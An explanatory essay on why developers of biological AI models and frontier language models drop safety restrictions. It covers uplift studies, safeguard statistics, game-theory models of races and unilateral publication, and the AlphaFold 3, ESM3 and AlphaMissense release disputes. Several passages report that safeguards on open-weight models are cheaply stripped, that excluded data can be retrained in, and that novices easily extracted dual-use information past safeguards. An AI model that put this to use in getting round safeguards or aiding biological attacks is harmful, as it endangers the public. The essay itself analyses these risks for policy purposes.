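# Competitive pressures against caution in AI-enabled biotechnology: profit, prestige, fears for innovation and the US-China rivalry

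## Why developers of biological AI might hold back, and what pushes against it

Biological AI models are trained mainly on biological data, such as protein structures or DNA sequences. They predict how molecules and genomes behave, and some design new ones. Frontier language models, the general-purpose systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on all kinds of text, but can also answer hard biological questions and run biological software. Researchers use both to look for drugs, plan experiments and study disease.

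The same abilities could help someone cause an epidemic. Biologists call knowledge or tools that can both help and harm "dual use". Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity across Google DeepMind's models, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information behind a bioweapon "is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine".

A developer worried about the risks of biological AI can give up some capability, openness, speed or sales to lower them, but a rival may not do the same. How cautious developers remain under competition depends on how large the danger is, how much they must give up, and who bears the damage if things go wrong.

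### What the models do, and how a developer can hold back

A chemist can give a biological AI model a target and get back candidate amino-acid sequences for a protein that binds to it. Other models propose changes to a genome, or use a virus's sequence to predict how easily it will spread and which drugs it will resist. Vaccine makers want these predictions about viruses, which might also be useful to attackers. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a catalogue of 1,196 models released since September 2024, tools for designing proteins and small drug-like molecules make up nearly half of the field.

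Frontier language models, by contrast, summarise papers, explain why an experiment may have failed and help to plan the next one. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that the main risk from chatbots is that they could lower the skill an attacker needs, while some biological tools could advance the science and make deadlier attacks possible. The Belfer Center, a policy institute at Harvard, considers lower barriers to attack the more immediate problem.

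The distinction is blurring because developers now build agents, which add planning and memory to a language model and let it operate other software, including biological tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body for the leading AI companies, warns that combining agents with biological tools may create risks that neither poses to the same degree alone.

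Developers have several ways to hold back:

- They can leave hazardous data, such as the genomes of certain viruses, out of the training set (data exclusion).
- They can train a language model to refuse some questions, or run a filter that blocks the answers.
- They can keep the trained parameters, or weights, on their own servers and offer the model only as a service.
- They can give the riskier capabilities only to users whom they have vetted (managed access, which companies often call trusted access).
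- They can delay a release, or never make it.

One more check, the screening of orders for custom DNA, lies with the firms that make the DNA.

Some of these measures are much easier to undo than others, mainly because of open weights. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run and retrain it, and nobody can recall it. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, reports in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" to strip the safeguards from open-weight language models. Data exclusion has a similar weakness because, as Epoch AI points out, someone who holds the weights can train the missing data back in. A developer who wants restraint to last may therefore have to give up openness as well, which is a lot to ask in academic biology.

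### How strong the evidence of danger is

Researchers measure the danger from language models as uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they already had, usually the internet. The two most informative public studies of novices, both from February 2026, seem at first to contradict each other.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 people with very little laboratory experience into a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone got safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models, and after that nobody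 helped them. Their five tasks together modeled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with harmless stand-ins for anything dangerous.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). With only nine successes, that difference is noise. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the main result rules out very little by itself.

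The secondary results lean the other way. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, and more of them succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance). After the fact, the team fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that success at a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). That range runs from a moderate hindrance to well over a doubling, but under the model the probability that the true effect is positive is about 85%.

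Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single language model, and the AI group's trust in its AI tools fell over the weeks. The models explained step-by-step routines well enough but often got sequences and reagents wrong.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on biology tasks done at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background and 47 with science and programming skills answered difficult biology questions or worked on long design and coding problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests for which expert scores existed, novices with AI beat the experts, who had only the internet. Almost nine in ten participants said they had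 little difficulty getting dual-use information out of the models despite the safeguards.

That study also has weaknesses. The participants knew which group they were in, a few found some of the test questions posted online, and the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have made the novices look better by comparison. The language models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them, so the study partly measured people copying good answers. Still, it is hard to attribute an effect that large to these weaknesses alone.

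The two findings are consistent if the hard part of biology is practical skill. A novice can get a correct answer from a language model and pass it on, but keeping cells alive for weeks takes practice, and so does noticing that an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues offer roughly this explanation, along with a more worrying one, that their volunteers may have used the models poorly and more proficient users would do better. They also caution against reading their result as a worst case. They did not test acquiring materials or ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project, and they used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced several times.

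SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, runs tests without human participants on models from nine companies. It finds that frontier models have passed its human-expert baselines and are still improving. However, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing tests provide no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. It also concludes that Anthropic was "largely justified" in tightening its precautions anyway, because the tests show that the risk is plausible.

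There is less evidence about biological AI models, since few people have run anything like a trial. In 2025, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, judged that the tools of the time could help to design simpler things such as individual molecules but could not design a new virus from scratch, largely because suitable data were lacking. It also found that turning any design into a physical organism remained a bottleneck. The judgement about viruses is now out of date. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre in California, in which a genome model generated complete viral genomes and 16 of the designs worked. Those viruses infect bacteria, not people. Trained scientists did the laboratory work, so turning a design into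 an organism is still a bottleneck.

Some researchers think the literature as a whole goes further than its evidence supports. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the studies available then, called them "nascent, often speculative" or limited in method, and found no immediate risk from either type of model. This criticism was reasonable because, before the trial by Hong and colleagues, the few public studies of hands-on laboratory work had ten participants or fewer. It is weaker now, although neither that trial nor the computer-based study comes close to testing an actual attack, and perhaps no ethical study could. RAND's Guerra, who is worried about the risk, also concedes that information is one small step on a long pathway and that the risk from end to end is very hard to test.

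A developer who holds back immediately loses users or publishes a weaker paper, in exchange for a somewhat lower chance of an event that has never happened.

### How many models carry safeguards

Outside the big language-model companies, few developers have added safeguards. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, an earlier Epoch AI count published by Villalobos and Atanasov in 2025, found safeguards of any kind in fewer than 3% of more than 360 biological models, with the most capable models somewhat better protected. In the newer and larger Epoch AI catalogue, 3.2% of models have safeguards. The share is 95% among frontier language models and 1.4%, or about 17 models, among the rest.

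The 1.4% is a poor measure of recklessness because many of these tools, such as those that predict whether a small molecule will make a good drug, may need no safeguards. The catalogue also records only what developers wrote in their papers, and does not show whether the safeguards work.

For the Global Risk Index, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, graded the most advanced tools by their potential for misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 tools were rated red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they need case-by-case review. The remaining half or so called for no action. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation by a member of the RAND Europe team (Zakaria, 2026), reports that over 60% of the red tools are open source. If developers matched their caution to the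 danger, one would expect the red tools to be closed.

### Four pressures against restraint

The simplest pressure is profit. Vetting users and running filters cost money, and a legitimate virologist whose question is refused can switch to a competitor's model. Companies also promote biology as a main reason to want powerful AI, and every restriction on biology weakens that pitch. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all hope their systems will speed up drug discovery, according to the Irish Times article that describes their biosecurity work.

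Academics gain prestige by publishing. Epoch AI finds that universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models, while companies are more prominent among the best-known ones. University groups have little to sell and compete instead for journal space, citations and grants, so they gain when other scientists build on their work. ESM-2, a family of protein models, is the base for 58 later models in the catalogue, the sort of influence that comes from giving a model away. Reviewers and readers also expect to be able to check results, and about 58% of the models come with open code for running them. A group therefore risks looking unscientific if it withholds its model and being beaten to publication if it delays.

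Unlike the pursuit of profit or prestige, the fear of stifling innovation needn't be selfish. Someone with no stake in any company or laboratory can still believe that restrictions will cost lives, by slowing a vaccine or shutting out a researcher in a poor country who can't get through the vetting. The argument has force because of dual use, meaning that defenders often need the same data an attacker would want. Advocates of safeguards accept this point. *Developing guardrails for AI biodesign tools*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, looks for measures that reduce misuse "without significantly hindering beneficial uses". But the more ambitious proposals do affect useful science. A RAND plan from August 2026 recommends protecting some of the same tools and datasets that contribute to current medical advances, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding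 against AI bioweapons* (2026).

Rivalry with China extends the developer's problem to the national level. The argument is that biotechnology brings wealth and military advantage, and that Chinese developers will carry on whatever Americans do, so restraint at home would give up the lead without improving safety. Its factual premise is partly right, since the United States and China together account for most of the models in the Epoch AI catalogue. But about 29% of the models whose developers' institutions are recorded there come from cross-border collaborations, which complicates the picture of two camps. NTI worries that, under this reasoning, the race for AI supremacy "could devolve into a race to the bottom on safety".

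These pressures reinforce each other, and people don't always state their main motive. A company worried about its sales can argue that a restriction would hurt patients or help China. The argument about patients could still be right, but the possibility of another motive is a reason to ask how much a given restriction would harm them.

### Two firms and a restriction

An example with invented numbers shows how developers who would all prefer a cautious industry can end up in an incautious one.

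In a simple example, two firms sell similar biological models. If both restrict their models, each earns 10. A firm that drops its restrictions saves 1 in costs and takes 3 in business from a rival that keeps them. Each unrestricted release also causes an expected harm of 6 (the damage from misuse multiplied by its probability). Each firm bears 1 of that 6, and the rest of the world bears the other 4.

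Suppose firm B keeps its restrictions. If firm A keeps its own, it earns 10. If A drops them, it saves 1, takes 3 in business from B and bears 1 in harm from its own release, so it earns 10 + 1 + 3 − 1 = 13. Now suppose B drops its restrictions. If A keeps its own, it loses 3 in business to B and bears 1 in harm from B's release, so it earns 10 − 3 − 1 = 6. If A drops them too, neither firm takes business from the other. A saves 1 and bears 1 in harm from each of the two releases, so it earns 10 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 9.

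| Firm A earns | B restricts | B drops restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 10 | 6 |
| A drops restrictions | 13 | 9 |

A does better by dropping the restrictions whatever B does, getting 13 instead of 10 if B keeps them and 9 instead of 6 if B drops them. The same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both drop the restrictions and get 9 each, though they would have gotten 10 each by keeping them. The rest of the world loses much more, as its expected harm rises from 0 to 8.

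Suppose a law or an insurer now makes the releasing firm bear 5 of the 6 in harm, while the rival still bears 1. If B restricts, A earns 10 by restricting and 10 + 1 + 3 − 5 = 9 by dropping its restrictions. If B has dropped its restrictions, A earns 6 by restricting and 10 + 1 − 5 − 1 = 5 by dropping. A now earns more by restricting in both cases, even though the two firms compete as hard as before. Dropping restrictions is worth 4 to a firm before counting any harm, so the firm gains by restricting if it bears more than 4 of the harm from its own release, and by dropping if it bears less.

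The firms in this example choose once, whereas real companies face the choice repeatedly. If each drops its restrictions for good as soon as the other does, the first to drop them gains 3 once and then loses 1 in every later round, so restraint can last between firms that expect to compete for a long time and can see what the other is doing. Rivals in this industry do at least talk to each other. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them to a new British AI Biosecurity Lab. Customers may also care about safety. If dropping restrictions won no business from the rival, the saving of 1 would only cancel the 1 of harm, and the firm would gain nothing by it.

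The example also leaves out what users gain from an unrestricted model, which is the basis of the worry about innovation. If each unrestricted release brought medicine a benefit of more than 5, that benefit plus the saving of 1 would outweigh the harm of 6, and restricting would be a mistake. People who disagree about biological AI often agree about the incentives but disagree about the size of the medical benefit and of the harm, neither of which anyone has measured well.

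Liability would also be hard to apply in practice. Somebody would have to trace an outbreak to a particular model, and a pandemic would cause damage worth many times a firm's assets, so the firm could pay for only a fraction of it.

### Replaceability

The example assumes that every release adds its own 6 of harm, but often a release will add less, because an attacker gains little from a second model if a rival has already published an equivalent one. Replaceability is the degree to which a rival would soon supply whatever a cautious developer withholds.

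In the extreme case, the second release adds no harm at all. With the original shares, two firms that both drop their restrictions then earn 10 + 1 − 1 = 10 each, the same as when both restrict. They no longer have even a shared interest in caution, though the world outside still bears a harm of 4. Strict liability also weakens. If the two firms split the single harm of 6, each earns 10 + 1 − 3 = 8 when both drop their restrictions, while a firm that alone keeps its restrictions earns 6. Restricting is still the better choice when the rival restricts (10 against 9), but a firm that expects its rival to drop its restrictions will drop its own too. The outcome depends on what each firm believes about the other, so the claim that "they will build it anyway" can help to make itself true.

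Many biological models are easy to replace. Zakaria counts 1,131 tools from 76 countries and notes that developers can build many of them with modest computing power and open data. Most are small by current standards, and Epoch AI finds that about one in five is a retrained version of an existing model. The largest biological models are harder to copy because training them can cost millions of dollars, and only a handful of companies can build a frontier language model.

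Epoch AI judges that progress in biological AI depends more on the availability and quality of data than on computing power. If so, withholding a rare and hazardous dataset may achieve more than withholding a model trained on public data, because competitors can't replace the dataset just by buying more computing power. Replacing a withheld model still takes time, and a delay of some months is useful if vaccine makers and DNA suppliers take advantage of it.

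### Races with more than two runners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. They note that the model also applies to other technological races in which the winner gains a large advantage.

Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

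Consider teams that don't know how capable anyone is, themselves included. A team that trims its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. Against this, it runs an extra risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With *µ* = 1, full enmity and two teams, each settles on a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it's 80%. Halve the enmity and two teams take every precaution, while five still run a 60% risk.

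If the two teams at full enmity learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Learning that it is behind, or only just ahead, gives a team a reason to take more risks. By this logic, reports that a rival is close can be dangerous whether or not they are accurate. Adding teams can reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than corner-cutting, because more teams make it more likely that a strong and therefore careful one wins.

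Biology fits the race model loosely. Some governments do regard each other with enmity, but there is no finish line after which one biological model has won and the others stop mattering. The harm would come mostly from people misusing a biological model, and they could misuse the runner-up's too. The race model also assumes that precautions slow a team down, and some may not. A company that designs cancer drugs might leave data on dangerous viruses out of its model's training and lose nothing it cares about. In the race model, this corresponds to a large *µ*, which weakens the pressure to cut corners.

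### One optimist is enough

The problems described so far all come from developers acting in their own interest. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that such problems can arise even when everyone means well. Suppose several people can each take some step alone, such as publishing a hazardous result, and each will do so only if they judge it good for the world. Everyone's judgement contains some error. If the step is actually harmful, it will still happen if just one person is optimistic enough to take it, and this becomes more likely as the number of people grows.

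If each of *N* laboratories has a probability *p* of wrongly judging publication safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With 20 laboratories, each right 95% of the time, the chance that all hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 64%. With five laboratories, it is about 23%. Since publication is hard to reverse, the most optimistic laboratory in effect decides for all of them. This seems to describe university groups better than a race does, because they are numerous and mostly believe that openness serves the public. Zakaria counted 24 countries of origin for the 57 advanced tools in the Global Risk Index.

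Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should lean towards what the others would do. They can pool their evidence, or each can require a higher estimated value before acting alone. In one version of their model, a single decision-maker should act whenever the estimated value is above zero, but each of four should wait until their estimate is at least one standard deviation of the error above zero.

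The 64% figure depends heavily on the laboratories making their mistakes independently. Laboratories read the same papers and consult the same biosecurity experts, so their mistakes overlap. If all 20 always erred together, the risk would stay at 5%. The model also assumes that publishing is harmful. When publishing is beneficial, one bold laboratory benefits everyone by going ahead, and a habit of deferring to the group can let one excessively cautious member block something good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply, argues this and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record doesn't support their principle. Science owes a good deal to people who went ahead when their colleagues disapproved. For the narrow class of results that could help to start an epidemic, though, one wrong publication may do so much more harm than a late one that the general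 record is a poor guide.

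## AlphaFold 3 and ESM3: withholding a model for safety or for profit

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is withholding a model to prevent misuse or to protect sales. Biologists have argued about this most over AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, published in May 2024 without the code or the weights. Some researchers suspect that developers use biosecurity as an excuse for commercial secrecy. That suspicion is mostly misplaced for AlphaFold 3, because DeepMind openly gave a commercial reason and said the model was safe to release, but it is harder to dismiss for AlphaMissense, an earlier DeepMind model.

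### What AlphaFold 3 predicts

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so chemists want to know what shape the two take together. AlphaFold 2, from 2021, predicted the shapes of proteins. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) describe a successor that also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, a class that includes many drugs.

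A user enters the sequence of each protein or nucleic acid and a line of text describing each small molecule. The first part of the network builds a table of how every pair of units in the complex relates, refining it through 48 successive blocks. The second part starts with the atoms in random positions and uses the table to remove the randomness step by step until a structure emerges. This method can invent a tidy structure where the real protein is floppy. The team reduced the problem by adding an older model's predictions to the training data, since these show floppy regions as long loose loops.

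The team tested AlphaFold 3 on small molecules using 428 structures published in 2021 or later and a version of the model trained only on data from before October 2019. A prediction counted as correct if the small molecule was within about 2 ångströms (a fifth of a nanometre) of its true position. AlphaFold 3 did far better than Vina, a standard program for this task, even though Vina was given information from the solved structure. On RNA, it did worse than the best competition entry that had help from human experts.

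All the scientific data behind the model came from public sources, chiefly the Protein Data Bank, an open archive of experimentally determined structures. A rival therefore needed the method and enough computing power, but no secret data.

### A Nature paper without the code

Nature published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024. Readers got pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm that a computer can't run, instead of the code. They also got a free website called AlphaFold Server, which was for non-commercial use only and allowed ten predictions a day. At that rate, screening 10,000 pairs of proteins would take 1,000 days, or 500 days after DeepMind later raised the limit to 20. Users also had to pick small molecules from a fixed list, so they couldn't run predictions for new drug candidates, one of the main abilities the paper claimed for the model.

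The reason DeepMind gave for restricting access to AlphaFold 3 was to protect Isomorphic's business. Pushmeet Kohli, its head of AI science, told Nature that the company wanted to give scientists access while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). Isomorphic already had partnerships with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis, according to Fortune (2024).

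On the same day, DeepMind published its biosecurity assessment, *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*. In it, Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) report that the company had consulted more than 50 experts over the life of the AlphaFold project, in fields from DNA synthesis to virology and national security. Griffin and colleagues compared AlphaFold 3 with what anyone could already use, including the viral structures in the Protein Data Bank, and concluded that it "can be safely released" and would not materially raise the risk above that from other available structure predictors. They also announced that the server would block a small number of viral protein sequences, as a trial of screening methods that more powerful models might need later.

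Nature raised biosecurity as a possible reason for withholding the code. Its editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, said in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) that the journal weighs many factors in such decisions, "including the potential implications for biosecurity". She was describing a general policy and did not call AlphaFold 3 dangerous. In *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* (2024), Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student in computer science, took her to be offering biosecurity as the explanation and objected that DeepMind had never explicitly given that reason. According to the trade publication GEN, John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, told the press that the benefits to science far outweighed the marginal risks.

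Ten scientists protested in a letter to Nature, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues). They complained that outsiders could neither check the AlphaFold 3 paper's claims nor build on them, and that turning the pseudocode into working software would take months. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for Nature and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. He told GEN that he had warned the editors against publishing without code, and GEN reports that Nature then gave him no chance to review the revised version.

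The signatories accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected to DeepMind getting the prestige of a peer-reviewed paper without meeting the usual conditions. As Johnson points out, Nature's own policy requires authors to make code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications". An academic group that keeps its code secret may therefore lose the publication. By relaxing this condition for DeepMind, Nature weakened the incentive to share code for a company that already had a commercial reason to withhold it.

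Nature replied in an editorial that most of the world's research is privately funded and never appears in peer-reviewed journals, so journals should encourage companies to submit what they can. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, called the result an apparent double standard that could lower the field's norms. I think partial disclosure may be better than none, but academics may still reasonably ask why they don't get the same terms.

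Withholding AlphaFold 3's code probably did little harm to patients. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist quoted by GEN, cautioned that a good structure does not lead directly to a drug or improve a drug's chances of passing toxicity tests. The harm was greater for researchers who develop methods. They had used AlphaFold 2's open code to build faster servers, adapt the model to particular kinds of protein and study when it fails. They could do none of this with AlphaFold 3 through a website with a daily quota.

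### The release and the open copies

Within a week of the paper's publication, AlphaFold 3 researchers at DeepMind and Isomorphic announced on X that they would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. The letter had more than 500 signatures by then, and more than 1,000 by the end of May. The timing suggests that the protest influenced the decision, although they may have planned an academic release anyway.

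The release came on 11 November 2024, just inside the deadline. The terms, as quoted by The Decoder, allow only non-commercial organisations such as universities, charities and government bodies, or people working on their behalf, to use the weights and predictions, and only for non-commercial purposes. Anyone could download the code, but users had to apply for the weights and wait two to three days for approval, according to a user's note, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024). Later that month, *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) directed Nature's readers to the code for running the model.

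These terms fit a commercial motive better than a safety one. A drug company with excellent security can't use the weights for its own research, while a university researcher can have them within days. The application form gives DeepMind a record of who has the weights, which has some security value, but a developer worried mainly about misuse would have little reason to treat commercial and non-commercial users differently.

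By then other groups were building their own versions. AlQuraishi's laboratory had started on one within weeks of the paper, working from the pseudocode. Chai-1, Boltz-1, ByteDance's Protenix and Baidu's HelixFold3 all follow the AlphaFold 3 approach. By February 2026, models of this kind had come close to matching the original, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. One of them, Boltz-2, which scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released in 2025, also predicts how tightly a potential drug binds to its target. Its open-source licence allows commercial use, so the companies that AlphaFold 3's terms exclude can use it.

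AlphaFold 3 was therefore highly replaceable. Even if DeepMind had never released the weights, rivals would have come close to its performance within 21 months of the paper, and probably sooner. If the model had been dangerous, keeping the weights secret would have delayed copies for a limited time, and the pseudocode would have shortened that delay. Publishing pseudocode was an odd compromise for safety, since it gave well-funded laboratories enough detail to copy the model but gave reviewers too little to check it.

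### Isomorphic keeps the next model to itself

On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic announced IsoDDE, a "drug-discovery engine" that it has not released in any form. In a 27-page technical report, the company claims that IsoDDE predicts binding strength better than Boltz-2 or slower physics-based methods, and that its predictions of how antibodies attach to their targets are state of the art. Scientific American reported that researchers were impressed, and AlQuraishi compared the advance to a hypothetical AlphaFold 4. But Isomorphic produced the figures itself and disclosed little about how to achieve them.

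Isomorphic does not present this secrecy as a safety measure. Its president, Max Jaderberg, attributed the results to a combination of computing power, data and algorithms, and the company has no plans to reveal the details. Its deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis could be worth billions of pounds, which gives it sufficient commercial reason for secrecy.

How soon others can catch up depends on where the improvement came from. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, noted that Isomorphic had tried hard to get drug companies' private structures, so outsiders can't tell how much such data contributed. If it contributed a lot, public researchers may struggle to match IsoDDE however much computing power they have. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2 and now leads a non-profit company built around it, doubts that private data was essential, because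 his team is still making gains with public data. The history of AlphaFold 3 supports his view, though he has a stake in the answer.

IsoDDE also lends some support to Nature's argument for meeting companies halfway, because a company can avoid a journal's strict rule on code by not publishing there. The protesters had written that the amount of detail in the AlphaFold 3 paper would suit a company website. The company report on IsoDDE gave even less detail. Nobody has shown that the protest caused this, and the drug deals are enough to explain it.

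Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (July 2026), a joint statement with Isomorphic, offers "trusted partners" access to the companies' closed models for defending against epidemics. It also announces a unit at Isomorphic that will use IsoDDE to design drugs and other countermeasures for governments and non-profits during outbreaks. This would be a real public benefit if it happens. But it makes the companies' motives harder to judge, because a company could limit access to selected partners for either safety or profit. How they treat a qualified applicant who competes with Isomorphic would be better evidence of their motives.

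### ESM3: a filtered model for the public

ESM3 is a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale and the successor to the ESM-2 family. A user can specify part of a sequence, part of a structure or keywords for the protein's function, and ESM3 proposes a protein that fits. AlphaFold 3 only predicts the structure of molecules the user supplies. Griffin and colleagues argue from this difference that AlphaFold needs a different approach to biosecurity from design tools, and by the same reasoning ESM3 warrants more caution than AlphaFold 3.

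EvolutionaryScale kept the larger versions of ESM3 commercial and released a smaller one, ESM3-open. According to Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, a submission to the US AI Safety Institute, the company filtered the open model's training data to remove sequences unique to viruses, sequences from the US government's list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, and sequences matching certain keywords associated with viruses and toxins. The full ESM3 had no such filter and was still not public in December 2024.

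The company then compared ESM3-open with the full ESM3 and a version of ESM-2. The tests included predicting protein structure, protein function and, without task-specific training, the fitness of viruses. This comparison lets outsiders see how much useful performance the filter removed and how it affected the worrying capability. It can't show that the filter's effect will last once the weights are public.

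The company could have chosen to sell the larger models for either profit or safety, so that decision is not evidence of its motive. The filter is better evidence of concern for safety, because it took time to build and test and made the free model worse for legitimate virus research. The weaker free model may help sell the full one to vaccine makers, but a company that only wanted to steer customers towards its paid product would have had more profitable things to remove than data on viruses and toxins.

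### Testing the pretext charge

Curtis and colleagues are members or associates of Rosetta Commons, a consortium of laboratories that develop software for modelling and designing proteins. They report concern in their community that companies have used biosecurity as a pretext for delaying or withholding models. Their main example is AlphaMissense, which predicts the effects of small mutations in proteins. When DeepMind published it in Science in September 2023, it released the code but withheld the weights to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications".

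DeepMind did give safety as its reason for withholding the trained AlphaMissense model, though some researchers doubted that it was the only one. Johnson, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that DeepMind's responsible AI team and an anonymous outside biosafety expert had assessed the decision. Outsiders can't question an anonymous expert, so this offers limited reassurance. But DeepMind also published the code, which helped anyone who wanted to rebuild the model and would be an odd choice if the company's real aim was secrecy. Johnson recommends the release as a precedent because other scientists can reproduce the model with effort, but a bad actor can't simply download it.

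A company can care about both safety and profit. Asking whether it would have imposed the same restriction for profit alone is therefore more useful than asking which motive is the real one.

| Restriction | Developer's stated reason | Would profit alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaMissense: code published, weights withheld | Safety | Possibly, though the code helps rivals |
| AlphaFold 3 server: no new drug candidates, no commercial use | Isomorphic's drug discovery | Yes |
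| AlphaFold 3 server: a few viral proteins blocked | Trial of safety screening | No |
| ESM3-open: virus and toxin data removed | Safety | Only in part |
| IsoDDE: no public access | Commercial secrecy | Yes |

The charge that DeepMind used safety as a pretext for withholding AlphaFold 3 fails, whatever one thinks of Nature's handling of the paper, because DeepMind's original justification was commercial. Curtis and colleagues argue that the promise to release the weights within six months raised questions about that justification. But the promise shows that DeepMind thought Isomorphic could accept academics having the model, and it is consistent with the company's statement in May that the model was safe.

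It remains unclear whether DeepMind withheld AlphaMissense for safety or for profit. Its account of the decision is plausible, and its critics reasonably suspect a commercial motive but have no direct evidence. The critics also have a stake in the matter, because they lose access when a company withholds a model. The two groups of critics overlap, since Johnson both signed the letter to Nature and co-wrote the Rosetta Commons submission.

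### How widespread the distrust is

Curtis and colleagues also surveyed their community. In November 2024 they shared the survey by QR code at European RosettaCon, a meeting in Denmark, and then posted it on the consortium's Slack. About 75% of the responses came in during the meeting. Between 51 and 54 people answered each question about their views.

Roughly half of respondents had come across at least one article whose safety or security implications concerned them. Opinions varied widely on whether safety or security ever justifies limiting access to protein design tools. Most did not find the justifications given for past limits credible.

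The survey is weak evidence about biologists in general, and not very strong evidence about Rosetta Commons, which has hundreds of members in more than 100 laboratories. Even a random sample of 54 people would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and this sample was not random. Most respondents were in Europe, and people with strong views were probably more likely to answer. Many may have used protein models without ever having to decide whether to release one. The survey also came six months after the AlphaFold 3 dispute, which had annoyed researchers in this field more than those in most others. The question about credibility covered past restrictions in general, so a respondent could have been thinking of AlphaMissense, Nature's remarks about AlphaFold 3 or something else.

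Many of these researchers had seen work that worried them, so they were not simply dismissing the risk, yet they distrusted the reasons others gave for restricting access. If that combination is common, every dubious appeal to safety makes restraint harder for the next developer, who may have a good reason to withhold a model and not be believed.

Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*, a 2026 summary of the debate, reports that experts are still divided over strict gatekeeping, partly because poorly funded laboratories depend on open software. Curtis and colleagues add that a small academic group may be unable to vet users year after year, so a rule requiring this might force the group to withdraw its model.

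### A pledge to test models before release

In March 2024, two months before the AlphaFold 3 paper, protein designers tried to set their own rules by publishing a set of values and commitments called Responsible AI x Biodesign. Signatories promised to develop tests for dangerous capabilities in models, run them before release, and buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. They also agreed that developers should limit access to systems with "identified meaningful and unresolved risks".

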